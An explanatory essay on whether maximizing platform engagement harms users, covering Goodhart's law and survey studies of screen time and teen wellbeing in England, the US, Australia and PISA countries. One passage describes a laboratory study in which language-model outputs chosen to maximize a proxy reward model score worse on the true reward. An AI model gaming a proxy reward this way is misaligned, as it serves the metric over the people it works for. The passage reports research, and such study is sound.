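# The inverted-U relation between engagement and user wellbeing, and what it implies for maximizing engagement

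## What engagement, wellbeing and extremal Goodhart mean

Engagement is the measured use of a product, such as the hours a person spends on it, the sessions they start, the links they click and the messages they send. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes. Researchers have long compared the two, first for television and later for smartphones and social media. In several large surveys, moderate screen users report wellbeing as good as or better than that of non-users, while heavy users report worse wellbeing. Researchers call this pattern an inverted U because wellbeing plotted against daily hours of use rises to a peak and then falls.

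Many companies try to raise engagement as far as they can. If use makes people better off up to some point and worse off beyond it, a company that keeps increasing use will help its users at first and harm them later. Writers on optimization call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. Whether the surveys support this conclusion depends on what the curve describes.

### Why companies optimize engagement

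Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. The paper draws on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to click, comment or share. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

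Engagement suits this job because companies can record it at almost no cost, without surveying users, and the data is available immediately. Speed matters because the experiments that companies use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for only one or two weeks. Engagement also brings in money, since more time in an app means more chances to show ads. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, named two main drivers of revenue, offering engaging experiences and earning money from that engagement. Advertising in Meta's apps supplied $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue.

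Value to the user is harder to observe than engagement, so engagement is used as a proxy, a quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal they care about. The two are related, since people seldom keep returning to an app that gives them nothing, and Li described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". But people also spend time on things they regret. In a 2018 passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows get more engagement on average, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt that formalizes how a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them, steering them toward options with high engagement and low satisfaction.

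The companies know that clicks are a poor guide. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks dropped in the short run but more users stayed in the long run. According to Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, company leaders would generally give up a significant amount of short-run engagement for a small gain in retention, the share of users who keep coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) estimates a user's long-term value from near-term behaviour such as saves and long clicks, and *Retentive Relevance* presents a survey measure that predicts next-day return better than engagement signals do. These are better proxies for continued use, but a person can return every day for years to a product that makes their life worse.

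### How researchers measure wellbeing

Researchers measure wellbeing mostly by asking people about it. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other questionnaires cover mood, such as how often a person felt cheerful over the past two weeks, or functioning, such as how well they concentrate and get on with others. One person's answer shifts with the day and the wording, so researchers average answers over many people.

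Because the scales differ in length and range, researchers usually convert differences into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores between people. If answers to a 0-to-10 question have an SD of 2 points, a difference of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point.

Wellbeing rarely guides product decisions because changes in it are small and slow to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting so small a shift requires thousands of survey answers and a long wait, whereas clicks respond within days. Cunningham and colleagues add that such null results do not show that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, since an experiment on individual users misses effects that work through other people or through what publishers choose to produce.

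### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms that can cause this: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and describe a decision-maker who accepts only states of the world in which M exceeds a threshold, where a higher threshold means stronger optimization.

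In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. A video service that promotes the videos with the longest watch times will pick some good ones and some that kept playing after the viewer fell asleep. Its top videos will be worth less than their watch times suggest, but still better on average than the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when goal and noise both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in the goal is the gain in the metric times Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), where Var is the variance, the square of the SD. If the noise varies as much as the goal does, the expected gain in the goal is half the gain in the metric. The fraction is never negative, so bell-curve noise by itself cannot turn the curve downward. However, *On Goodhart's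 law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that errors with long tails can make further optimization harmful.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric without changing whatever linked it to the goal. Suppose satisfied users open an app often, so the company sends everyone more notifications. People then open the app more but are no more satisfied, because satisfaction caused the original visits and the notifications did nothing to increase it.

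Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own aims and learns what the metric rewards. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, primarily in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups built around ethnic or religious identity. Cunningham and colleagues recount that their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement, because the ranking system rewarded it.

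In extremal Goodhart, the remaining mechanism, the proxy and the goal move together over the ordinary range but diverge at extreme values. This can happen without noise, a mistake about causes or an opponent. Someone who starts using a messaging app for half an hour a day may gain contact with friends, but may lose sleep if they later go from six hours to six and a half. Measured engagement rises by half an hour in both cases.

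### How the extremes differ from the ordinary range

The simplest curve with this property is a quadratic, a formula in which the input appears both as itself and squared. With h for hours of use per day and W for wellbeing:

W(h) = a + b1·h + b2·h²

Here a is wellbeing at zero hours, b1 is the slope at the start, and b2 determines how the curve bends. When h is small, h² is even smaller, so the b1 term dominates; as h grows, the squared term dominates. A positive b1 with a negative b2 gives an inverted U. The slope at any point is b1 + 2·b2·h, so the peak, where the slope is zero, is at h = −b1/(2·b2). If b2 is negative and b1 is zero or negative, wellbeing falls from the first minute and there is no inverted U.

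In an invented example, wellbeing after h hours of use, on a 0-to-10 scale, is W(h) = 7 + 0.2h − 0.05h². It starts at 7, peaks at 7.2 after two hours, returns to 7 at four hours and falls to 5.4 at eight.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart can happen, and the invented curve illustrates the one they call model insufficiency. The same relation holds everywhere, but the decision-maker has learned too simple a version of it. Suppose a company's users all spend an hour a day or less. Over that range wellbeing rises from 7 to 7.15, and the curve bends so little that a straight line fits almost perfectly. Extended to eight hours, the line gives 8.2, nearly three points above the true value. The data were accurate, but the squared term was too small to notice in the range they covered, and optimization moves people to where it is large.

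Their other form is a change of regime, in which the relation itself changes past some boundary. Perhaps the first three hours on a phone replace television and every later hour replaces sleep. Their simplest formula sets G = M + x when M is at or below a boundary value, and G = M + y above it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops suddenly at the boundary and then climbs again as M rises. In real cases the slope could change too. Better measurement helps less with this form than with the first. Very precise data on light users might reveal a slight bend, but no amount of data from below three hours reveals what happens when the phone starts to replace sleep.

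Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that extremal Goodhart failures may not be visible under weak optimization, and tend to appear only at higher levels of optimization than regressional and causal failures. So a product team that has seen engagement and satisfaction rise together for years has little evidence about what will happen to satisfaction at much higher levels of engagement.

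Gao and colleagues produced such a rise and fall in the laboratory. They worked with reward models, programs that predict which of two written answers a person would prefer. One large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained smaller ones on its outputs to act as proxies. They then had a language model write many answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The scores fitted a quadratic, d·(α − β·d), where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual output, and α and β are positive numbers. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Since simple noise could not explain the fall, they put it down mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the proxy was scoring answers unlike any it had trained on. The experiment did not involve human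 wellbeing and is not evidence about social media, but it does make the mechanism more than a thought experiment.

### Different people, or the same people

All of this assumes that W(h) is a dose-response curve, which shows the wellbeing that the same people would have at each level of use. A survey does not measure this directly. It records how much each person uses a product and how they feel. The researcher then averages the wellbeing of everyone at one hour, everyone at two hours, and so on, so each point on the resulting curve describes different people.

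The curve of average wellbeing across groups can differ completely from the dose-response curves of the people in them. Suppose use has no effect on anyone, and people with a serious difficulty, such as a long illness, score 5.5 for life satisfaction while everyone else scores 7.5. If 20% of non-users, 10% of moderate users and 40% of heavy users have such a difficulty, the group averages are 7.1, 7.3 and 6.7. These averages form an inverted U even though each person's dose-response curve is flat. Researchers call this selection, meaning that light and heavy users differed before their use began, and that difference explains the gap in wellbeing.

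Only the dose-response curve shows what maximizing hours will do to wellbeing. If selection explains the whole pattern, adding an hour to everyone's day neither raises the wellbeing of light users nor lowers that of heavy users. A company that relied on the rising side to predict that more hours would improve wellbeing would then be making a causal Goodhart error, not an extremal one.

The same survey curve can be read in three ways. The first takes it more or less at face value: moderate use is harmless or does some good, and heavy use does harm. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tested this idea in 2017 and called it the Goldilocks hypothesis. On this reading, engagement behaves as extremal Goodhart describes. On the second reading, harm starts early and is greatest for heavy users. The plainest version is the older displacement hypothesis, that each hour on screens replaces something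 better, which implies that a company raising hours does damage from the start. The third and most sceptical reading is that we can learn little about effects from hours, because so much depends on what people do in those hours and on who they were to begin with.

These readings differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether wellbeing rises before it falls and, if so, at how many hours it peaks. The second is whether long hours make people unhappy or unhappy people put in long hours. The third is whether any effect of hours is large enough, and similar enough from one person to the next, for a single curve to describe it.

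## The view that moderate use is harmless and heavy use is not

For a long time most researchers and doctors assumed the displacement hypothesis, which holds that each hour of screen time does about as much harm as the one before, because it replaces seeing friends, reading or exercise. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2017) credits the idea to Susan Neuman's 1988 work on television and reading. Advice to parents followed the same logic. The "2x2 rule", described in *How Much Is Too Much?* (Przybylski, Orben and Weinstein, 2020), recommended no screen time for children younger than two and no more than two hours a day for older children.

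Przybylski and Weinstein kept the idea of displacement but applied it only to heavy use. A teenager who spends the whole evening on a phone may well lose out on school and time with other people, but they argued that one who never uses a phone misses "important social information and peer pursuits". An amount between these extremes should be just right, and researchers should be able to find it in data.

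### What each hour replaces

To support the claim that too little use has drawbacks, Przybylski and Weinstein cite a 2015 survey in which 83% of adolescents said that social media made them feel more connected to their friends, and 68% said they had received support through digital technology at a difficult time. Among boys, 38% gave their gaming name as one of the first things they shared with someone they wanted to befriend, which boys who don't play games can't do.

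Wellbeing could peak at moderate use because of what each extra hour replaces. People who take up a new pastime usually give up first whatever they will miss least, so the later hours cut into sleep, homework and evenings with friends. The benefit of each hour probably shrinks as well. Finding out where everyone is meeting on Saturday takes a few minutes, and three more hours online add little to that. If the harm from each extra hour rises while its benefit falls, wellbeing peaks where the two are equal.

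Under this argument, unlike plain displacement, moderate users should have given up little of value compared with light users, and heavy users a good deal. *New data indicates moderation is key to social media use for teens*, from the Australian youth mental health institute Orygen, reports figures that fit this pattern. It found that 67% of both low and moderate users of social media took part in sports, against 55% of high users. Similarly, 63% of both low and moderate users would go to a parent or guardian for help on important issues, against 52% of high users. If every hour of social media displaced some sport, moderate users should have played less than low users, but the same share of both groups took part.

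The evidence on sleep is a problem for both hypotheses. In 2011 South Korea barred young people from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., partly so that they would sleep more. According to Przybylski and colleagues, researchers who later evaluated the law found that it neither improved sleep nor reduced addiction to technology. Perhaps the teenagers switched to another screen, or were awake for other reasons. Either way, people who game at night would not necessarily sleep during those hours if they stopped.

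### The survey of English 15-year-olds

Przybylski and Weinstein tested the two hypotheses using a survey of 15-year-olds in England. The organisers drew 298,080 names from the government's national database of pupils, and 120,115 teenagers, about 40%, gave usable answers. They completed the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale, which has 14 items on happiness, life satisfaction and how well a person functions alone and with others. Scores can range from 14 to 70. The average was 47.5, with a standard deviation of 9.55.

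The teenagers also estimated how much free time they spent on each of four activities: watching films and television, playing games, using computers for things like email and the internet, and using smartphones for things like social networking and chat. They answered separately for weekdays and weekends, which gave eight curves. More than 99.9% reported some daily use of at least one kind, so nearly all the teenagers at zero hours on the smartphone curve were doing at least one of the other activities.

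The researchers fitted a quadratic for each curve, then fitted it again with controls for sex, ethnicity and whether the teenager lived in a deprived area. Controlling for a variable means holding it constant, for instance by comparing girls with girls.

They had preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan in advance so that they could not try many analyses and report only the one that worked. They departed from the plan in three places. Two intended controls, whether the parents were married and whether the teenager was born in the UK, were not in the data. They also did not add the four activities into a single total, because about 20% of the sample reported more than 12 hours on a weekday and 35% reported more than 12 hours on a weekend day. Many of them were presumably using two screens at once.

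The remaining departure from the preregistered plan concerns the shape of the curve. After plotting the data, the researchers saw no activity for which wellbeing simply fell as hours rose, so they used models with both a linear and a squared term. That was a reasonable response to the plots, but it means they chose the form of the model partly after seeing the data. The English study is therefore a weaker test of the hypothesis than a fully preregistered study would be.

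### Where the peaks lie

With the controls included, all eight curves bent downward and had a peak above zero hours:

| Activity | Weekday peak | Weekend peak |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 35 min |
| Using smartphones | 1 h 57 min | 4 h 10 min |
| Watching films and television | 3 h 41 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Using computers | 4 h 17 min | 4 h 39 min |

Readers can check the reported peaks against the published coefficients. For smartphone use on weekdays, the linear coefficient b1 is 0.23 and the quadratic coefficient b2 is −0.06. The peak is therefore at −b1/(2·b2) = 0.23/0.12 ≈ 1.92 hours, or 1 hour 55 minutes. This differs from the reported peak by two minutes because the published coefficients are rounded.

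Every weekend peak comes at a higher level of use than the weekday peak for the same activity, by 22 minutes for computers and by 2 hours 13 minutes for smartphones. This is what we would expect from the argument about replaced hours, since a teenager can give up more time on a free day without losing much. Przybylski and Weinstein explain the differences between activities in a similar way. Someone at a computer can easily switch between tasks, whereas a game demands full attention and so interferes more with everything else on a school day.

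Selection could also produce this pattern. Playing games for five hours is fairly ordinary for a 15-year-old on a Saturday but less so on a school night, when a teenager who plays that long may already have been avoiding homework or have had nobody to see. Heavy weekday users would then report worse wellbeing than equally heavy weekend users even if gaming had no effect on either group.

The positions of the peaks also depend heavily on the controls. Without them, the linear coefficient, b1, for weekday smartphone use is −0.50, so the fitted curve falls from the first minute and has no peak. For weekday gaming, the linear and quadratic coefficients without controls are 3.56 and −0.33, which puts the peak at about 5 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 40 minutes with controls. Boys in the sample played far more than girls, and girls spent more time on smartphones. If boys also reported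 higher wellbeing, a comparison that ignored sex would make gaming look better for wellbeing and smartphone use look worse.

Controlling for sex is right here, but the three controls were rather crude and left out health, family life and friendships. Adding them moved one peak by more than three and a half hours and produced another where there had been none, so better controls might move the peaks again. The gaming peak is especially uncertain. Its b1 after controls is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.01 to 0.43, which includes zero. A b1 of zero would put the peak at zero hours, where it would be under the displacement hypothesis.

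A parent or company also can't add the peaks together to get a healthy total. A teenager at the peak for all four activities would log 11 hours 35 minutes of screen use on a weekday and more than 17 hours on a Saturday. Since the researchers dropped the combined measure, the study has no peak for total screen time.

### How much lower heavy users score

For hours beyond the peaks, Przybylski and Weinstein report an average effect size of d = −0.18. Cohen's d expresses an association as if it were a gap between two groups, in standard deviations, so −0.18 is like a difference of about 1.7 points on the 14-to-70 scale. They also note that these hours account for 1% or less of the variation in wellbeing, which restates the same effect sizes. The usual conversion from d to the share of variance, d²/(d² + 4), gives 0.8% for a d of 0.18 and 1.0% for 0.20, the largest value among the eight curves.

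For comparison, they calculated that wellbeing was higher by d = 0.54 among those who regularly ate breakfast and by d = 0.58 among those who slept regularly, differences about three times as large. They concluded that the possible harm from screens is fairly small even if the whole association is causal, and questioned whether paediatricians should spend scarce time discussing it with parents.

The comparison with breakfast is useful because few people can interpret the size of the effect from the number alone. The breakfast association is also observational, and a teenager who eats breakfast regularly may simply have an orderly home. The comparison with sleep is harder to accept. On the Goldilocks account, lost sleep is one of the main ways heavy use does harm. If a teenager sleeps badly because of a phone, poor sleep is part of the phone's effect, and treating the two as competing influences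 understates that effect.

Even −0.18 may be too large, because some teenagers give absurd answers to surveys for fun, and those who claim extreme hours may also claim extreme misery. Przybylski and Weinstein acknowledge that such answers might have exaggerated the link among the heaviest users.

### The American replication

Przybylski, Weinstein and Amy Orben repeated the test on data from the 2016 National Survey of Children's Health, which the US Census Bureau runs. This time they preregistered the curved model, the calculation of the peak and separate tests on either side of it. The sample was 35,718 children aged 6 to 17, fewer than the 55,000 or more they had expected, because the survey had moved to smaller annual rounds.

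Parents and other caregivers supplied all the answers. They rated eight statements about the child, such as whether the child finishes tasks or bullies others, as definitely, somewhat or not true. They also estimated the child's weekday hours with television, including video games played on it, and with computers, phones and other devices, choosing from six answers that ranged from none to four or more hours. The controls were much more extensive than in England. They covered the child's health and major life stresses, the family's money troubles, the neighbourhood and, after a request during peer review, the caregiver's mental health.

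Functioning was best at 1 hour 3 minutes of television a day and at 1 hour 19 minutes of device use. In the same analysis of 21,533 children from the 2017 round, the device peak was at 1 hour 20 minutes, but television had no peak. Instead, functioning declined very slightly as television time increased, and the decline grew steeper after 2 hours 11 minutes. The Goldilocks pattern therefore held in three of the four tests.

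The agreement between the two device peaks is impressive, given that caregivers could only answer in roughly whole hours. It is less clear how the American peak relates to the English ones. American children did best at 1 hour 19 minutes of all devices together, whereas English 15-year-olds did best at nearly two hours of smartphones and more than four hours of computers. The American children were younger on average, their caregivers rated them, and the questions were more about behaviour than happiness. Any of these differences could move a peak. Together, the two studies are much better evidence that a peak exists than that it falls at any particular number of hours.

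Przybylski and colleagues also estimated how many hours of use it would take for a caregiver to notice a difference. Earlier research on patients suggested that people can reliably detect a difference of about half an SD. On this survey, changing one of a caregiver's eight answers by a single step makes about that much difference. Past the device peak, functioning fell by 0.13 SD for each additional hour, so a drop of 0.5 SD takes a little under four more hours, which puts the threshold for devices at 5 hours 8 minutes. The same calculation for television gives about 4 hours 40 minutes.

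They took this as a sign that very few children, if any, use screens enough to show a noticeable difference. The data don't support a claim that strong. Caregivers gave the highest possible answer, "4 or more hours", for 15.7% of children when asked about devices and 8.8% when asked about television, and the data don't show how far above four hours those children were. The threshold also comes from extending a straight line past the last measured point. If the decline steepens with use, as an inverted U implies, caregivers would notice a difference at fewer hours than the threshold, and a difference can be real before they notice it.

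The researchers warned against adopting five hours as a limit, because the survey cannot rule out that difficulties lead to screen use. The survey also relied on a single informant. A worried parent may overestimate both the child's hours and the child's troubles, which would create a link where none exists or make a weak one look strong.

### Social media use among Australian students

Both of those surveys date from the mid-2010s and group social media with other uses of a phone or computer. The most prominent recent study, published by Ben Singh and four colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2026, deals with social media alone. It uses an annual survey of school students in South Australia that covers several aspects of wellbeing, including happiness, worry, life satisfaction and the ability to manage emotions. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes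 in Teens* reports that the study included 100,991 students in grades 4 to 12 between 2019 and 2022. *The relationships between school children's wellbeing, socio-economic disadvantage and after-school activities* (Kennewell, Curtis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same survey, counted a student as low on an aspect of wellbeing when their answers averaged below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

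Singh's team sorted the students into non-users, moderate users and highest users, and compared the odds of low wellbeing:

| Compared with moderate users | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Highest users, grades 7 to 9 | 3.13 | 2.25 |
| Non-users, grades 10 to 12 | 1.79 | 3.00 |

These are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of risk. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In the South Australia Department for Education's *Wellbeing and Engagement Collection* (2024), about 20% of students reported low life satisfaction. If the same is true of moderate users, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.13 gives odds of 0.78, which correspond to a risk of 44%. The risk for the heaviest-using girls would then be a little over twice that of moderate users, rather than the three times that Singh gave in MediaCat's *Labelling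 social media ‘addictive’ is too simplistic, says researcher*. That would still be a large difference, far larger than any in the English data.

The relation between social media use and wellbeing varied with age and sex, according to the study results quoted in *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens?* (Brown, 2026). Among girls, non-users had the highest wellbeing in grades 4 to 6, and moderate use was best only from grades 7 to 9 onward. Among younger boys, non-users and moderate users did about equally well. As boys got older, non-use was linked to progressively worse outcomes, and by grades 10 to 12 it was associated with more risk than the highest use.

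Abstaining from social media looks worse at 17 than at 10, as one would expect if too little of it harms teenagers by cutting them off from their peers. In a release from Adelaide University, Singh explained that younger children can meet their social needs offline, whereas by the middle teens social media has become a key setting for friendship and belonging. Displacement alone does not explain this age difference. The psychiatrist Victor Fornari suggested another explanation in HealthDay's *Can Teens Use Social Media Too Little for Their Own Good?* (2026), which is that avoiding social media may be a sign of existing isolation. That could also account for the age difference, because a 17-year-old who avoids social media is much more unusual than a 10-year-old who does.

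Brown adds that the pandemic years were a particularly bad time to be offline. The pandemic may have widened the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the survey's 2019 round preceded the pandemic and HealthDay reports that the patterns persisted across survey years.

### What counts as heavy use in the Australian study

The study's middle category is too wide to show where the peak lies. According to Salahi's *How much social media is 'OK' for kids?*, Singh's team counted only use between 3 and 6 pm on weekdays, and defined moderate use as anything above zero and below 12.5 hours a week. The highest category began at 12.5 hours. The window totals only 15 hours a week, so students in the highest category averaged at least two and a half of the three hours each afternoon on social media. The moderate category included both a student who spent two hours and twenty minutes on it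 every afternoon and one who looked at Instagram once a week. Singh's team acknowledged that such a measure "may not fully reflect total daily or habitual use", a line quoted in Pixel Envy's *Two Major Studies Indicate the Social Media Panic Doesn't Hold Up*.

The hours may also have been converted from a coarser measure. According to Kennewell and colleagues, the survey asked students how many days a week they used social media after school, with answers from never to five times a week. *Postpandemic After-School Activities Among Youths in Australia* (Zhou, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes the question the same way for 2019 to 2022. Five afternoons of two and a half hours make exactly 12.5 hours. If that is where the figure comes from, the top category contains everyone who used social media every weekday afternoon, whether for ten minutes or three hours.

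If the 12.5 hours is meant literally, Singh's heaviest users are an extreme group, and the result fits the idea that only excess is harmful. On the other reading, the group includes everyone who used social media on all five afternoons. Zhou and colleagues followed 14,350 students from Year 6 in 2019 to Year 9 in 2022, and over that time the share who did so rose from 26% to 85%, while the share who never used social media fell from 31% to under 3%. The heaviest users would then be typical 14-year-olds by the end of the study, and the students who did best would be the minority who used social media on some days and not others. Singh described heavy use to MediaCat as "around two or more hours each weekday after school", which is closer to the literal reading but looser than the published cut-off.

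Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* uses the study to argue that the ban may push teenagers who would have been moderate users with good outcomes into the group with worse ones. This argument treats a comparison of different students as a forecast of what would happen to the same student, despite Techdirt's own warnings about causation.

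It also assumes that staying off social media does a fixed amount of harm, when on the Goldilocks explanation the harm depends on how many other people use it. A teenager who is the only one in class without an account misses plans and jokes, but would miss less if no one else in the class had an account either. Brown doubts that keeping the whole class off social media would help much, because teenagers would move to group chats and leave some classmates out of those instead.

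## The view that harm starts early and is greatest for heavy users

Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, report that wellbeing peaks within the first hour of social media a day. If most teenagers spend longer than that, most of them are already in the range where more use goes with lower wellbeing, and the inverted U is not reassuring. They add that averages hide a large risk among the heaviest users. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, published in the same volume, the *World Happiness Report 2026*, conclude that the platforms are not safe for teenagers.

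### Life satisfaction in 47 countries

Twenge and colleagues used the 2022 round of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which the OECD runs mainly to compare how well students do at school. About 270,000 students aged 15 and 16, in 47 countries, reported how long they browse social networks such as Instagram and Facebook on a typical weekday and rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10.

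| Hours on a weekday | Girls' average | Share of girls | Boys' average | Share of boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.40 | 5.7% | 7.09 | 8.7% |
| Less than 1 | 6.71 | 16.8% | 7.39 | 22.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 6.64 | 36.2% | 7.38 | 34.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 6.40 | 22.9% | 7.29 | 18.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 6.26 | 10.7% | 7.29 | 8.5% |
| More than 7 | 6.07 | 7.8% | 7.20 | 6.4% |

Girls who browsed for less than an hour were the most satisfied, and about 78% of girls browsed for longer. Girls' average satisfaction was 0.64 points, or 0.24 SD, lower among the heaviest users than among the lightest. Boys' average satisfaction varied much less with use. The heaviest users scored 0.19 points below the lightest and slightly above boys who didn't use social networks.

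Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) analysed the same survey in *International evidence on happiness and social media* and also found that girls' wellbeing peaked at under an hour. They warn that the hours students reported are too high. Students' answers about seven online activities add up to more than three times the total they gave elsewhere in the survey, partly because people do several things online at once. The true peak may therefore be at even less use. But the social media question may not capture YouTube, which, under Haidt and Rausch's broader definition, accounts for about two of the nearly five hours a day that American teenagers spend on social media.

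The claim that harm starts early is the weakest part of the case. From the lightest users to those at one to three hours, the girls' average drops by 0.07 points, about 0.03 SD, and the boys' by 0.01 points. Nearly nine tenths of the girls' decline comes beyond that band. Przybylski and Weinstein's weekday peak for smartphones, just under two hours, falls inside the same band, so the two camps disagree about an almost flat stretch of the curve. They also report similar differences for heavy use, 0.18 SD in England and 0.24 SD among the PISA girls. They disagree much more about whether a difference of that size matters.

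### Where the pattern holds

The worldwide averages combine regions that differ greatly. The next table shows the gap in satisfaction, in SD, between the heaviest users (over seven hours) and the lightest (under one hour). A minus sign means the heaviest users are less satisfied.

| Region | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Ireland | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Western Europe | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −0.24 | −0.04 |
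| Asia | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Latin America | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The gap for British and Irish girls is nearly twice the worldwide gap. For boys, the gap is substantial only in the UK, Ireland and the rest of Western Europe. In Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa, boys who browse for more than seven hours are about as satisfied as boys who browse for less than one. Among girls in the Middle East and North Africa, non-users are the least satisfied, at 5.78, compared with 6.10 for the heaviest users. In Asia, girls who browse for one to three hours are the most satisfied.

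These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the idea that social media acts like a dose, with each hour doing the same harm everywhere. Helliwell and colleagues found that students' hours are similar across regions, so the gaps should be similar too. Yet Latin America has the largest share of students above five hours, 24%, and one of the smaller gaps.

Twenge and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, and that non-users in poorer countries may be poor. They could not check this because PISA had no suitable measure of family income. Poverty could explain why non-users score low, but not why the heaviest-using boys in Latin America are as satisfied as the lightest users. Twenge and colleagues also suggest that teenagers who spend more time on social media see more of their friends in person, which could offset some of the harm and fits those boys better.

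These comparisons leave out the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because they did not ask students about life satisfaction in 2022. Young people's happiness has fallen especially far in those countries, and much of the argument about social media takes place there.

### Why a correlation near zero can hide a risk

Psychologists usually summarize the link between use and wellbeing with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the data follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For girls in PISA, Helliwell and colleagues put r at −0.084, so the line accounts for 0.7% of the variation. Many psychologists call a link of this size small, but Twenge and colleagues reply that r is a poor way to judge it.

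A straight line can't show wellbeing rising and then falling. On the earlier invented curve, wellbeing peaks at two hours and returns to its starting level at four. If people are spread evenly over those four hours, the best straight line is flat and r is exactly zero. A line also gives little weight to small groups. The heaviest users make up only 6% to 8% of the PISA students, so even a serious problem among them would barely change the slope of a line fitted to everyone.

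Twenge and colleagues prefer relative risk, the share of heavy users with a bad outcome divided by the same share among light users. They count scores from 0 to 4 as low life satisfaction. Worldwide, the heaviest-using girls were 49% more likely than the lightest to report low satisfaction, and the heaviest-using boys were 44% more likely. Their most striking example is boys in Central and Eastern Europe, where the correlation is near zero (−0.01) but the heaviest users were 59% more likely than the lightest to report low satisfaction.

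The example is a good one, though more for the change in the spread of scores than for the curved relation they cite. These boys' average falls only from 7.81 among the lightest users to 7.70 among the heaviest, but heavy users more often give very low scores and also more often give a perfect 10. The correlation doesn't show the increase in very low scores, and a relative risk that counts only low scores leaves out the increase in perfect 10s.

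Twenge and colleagues also compare these effects with those in medicine, where the correlation between polio vaccination and paralytic polio is just 0.01 but the relative risk for unvaccinated people is 3.56. For seat belts and deaths in car accidents, the correlation is 0.07 and the relative risk is 3.43. As an invented example, suppose 10 in 100,000 vaccinated children and 36 in 100,000 unvaccinated children develop polio. The relative risk is 3.6, but r is only about 0.01 because nearly every child escapes polio either way, so knowing who had the vaccine barely helps to predict who will fall ill. A tiny correlation can therefore go with an effect that matters a great deal.

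Low life satisfaction is far more common than polio, so rarity can't explain the small correlation here. More importantly, researchers already know the vaccine prevents polio. Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media*, a critique that a wellbeing researcher largely left to the AI model Claude to write, makes this objection. Like a correlation, a relative risk from a single survey can't rule out selection.

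In most regions, boys who never browse social networks were about as likely as the heaviest users to report low satisfaction. Anyone who attributes the heavy users' extra risk to social media should, by the same logic, attribute the non-users' extra risk to going without it. Twenge and colleagues instead suggest that non-users may be poor or isolated, which would be a selection effect. They acknowledge that selection and reverse causation could also explain the heavy users' scores.

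### How large the difference is in absolute terms

A ratio can also make a small difference look large, because it leaves out how common the outcome is. Twenge and colleagues state their results as ratios, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the percentages. If scores follow a bell curve and anything below 4.5 counts as low, about 19% of the lightest-using girls worldwide and 29% of the heaviest-using girls report low satisfaction. The second figure is 1.5 times the first, which matches the published result of 49% higher, and the difference is about 10 girls in 100.

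That is not a trivial difference, but it looks smaller for the boys in Central and Eastern Europe, where the same method gives about 7% and 13%. The ratio between those figures is higher than the published one, so the real difference is probably four or five boys in 100. Although the relative increase is larger for these boys (59%, compared with 49% for the girls), it amounts to about half as many extra unhappy teenagers per 100 heavy users.

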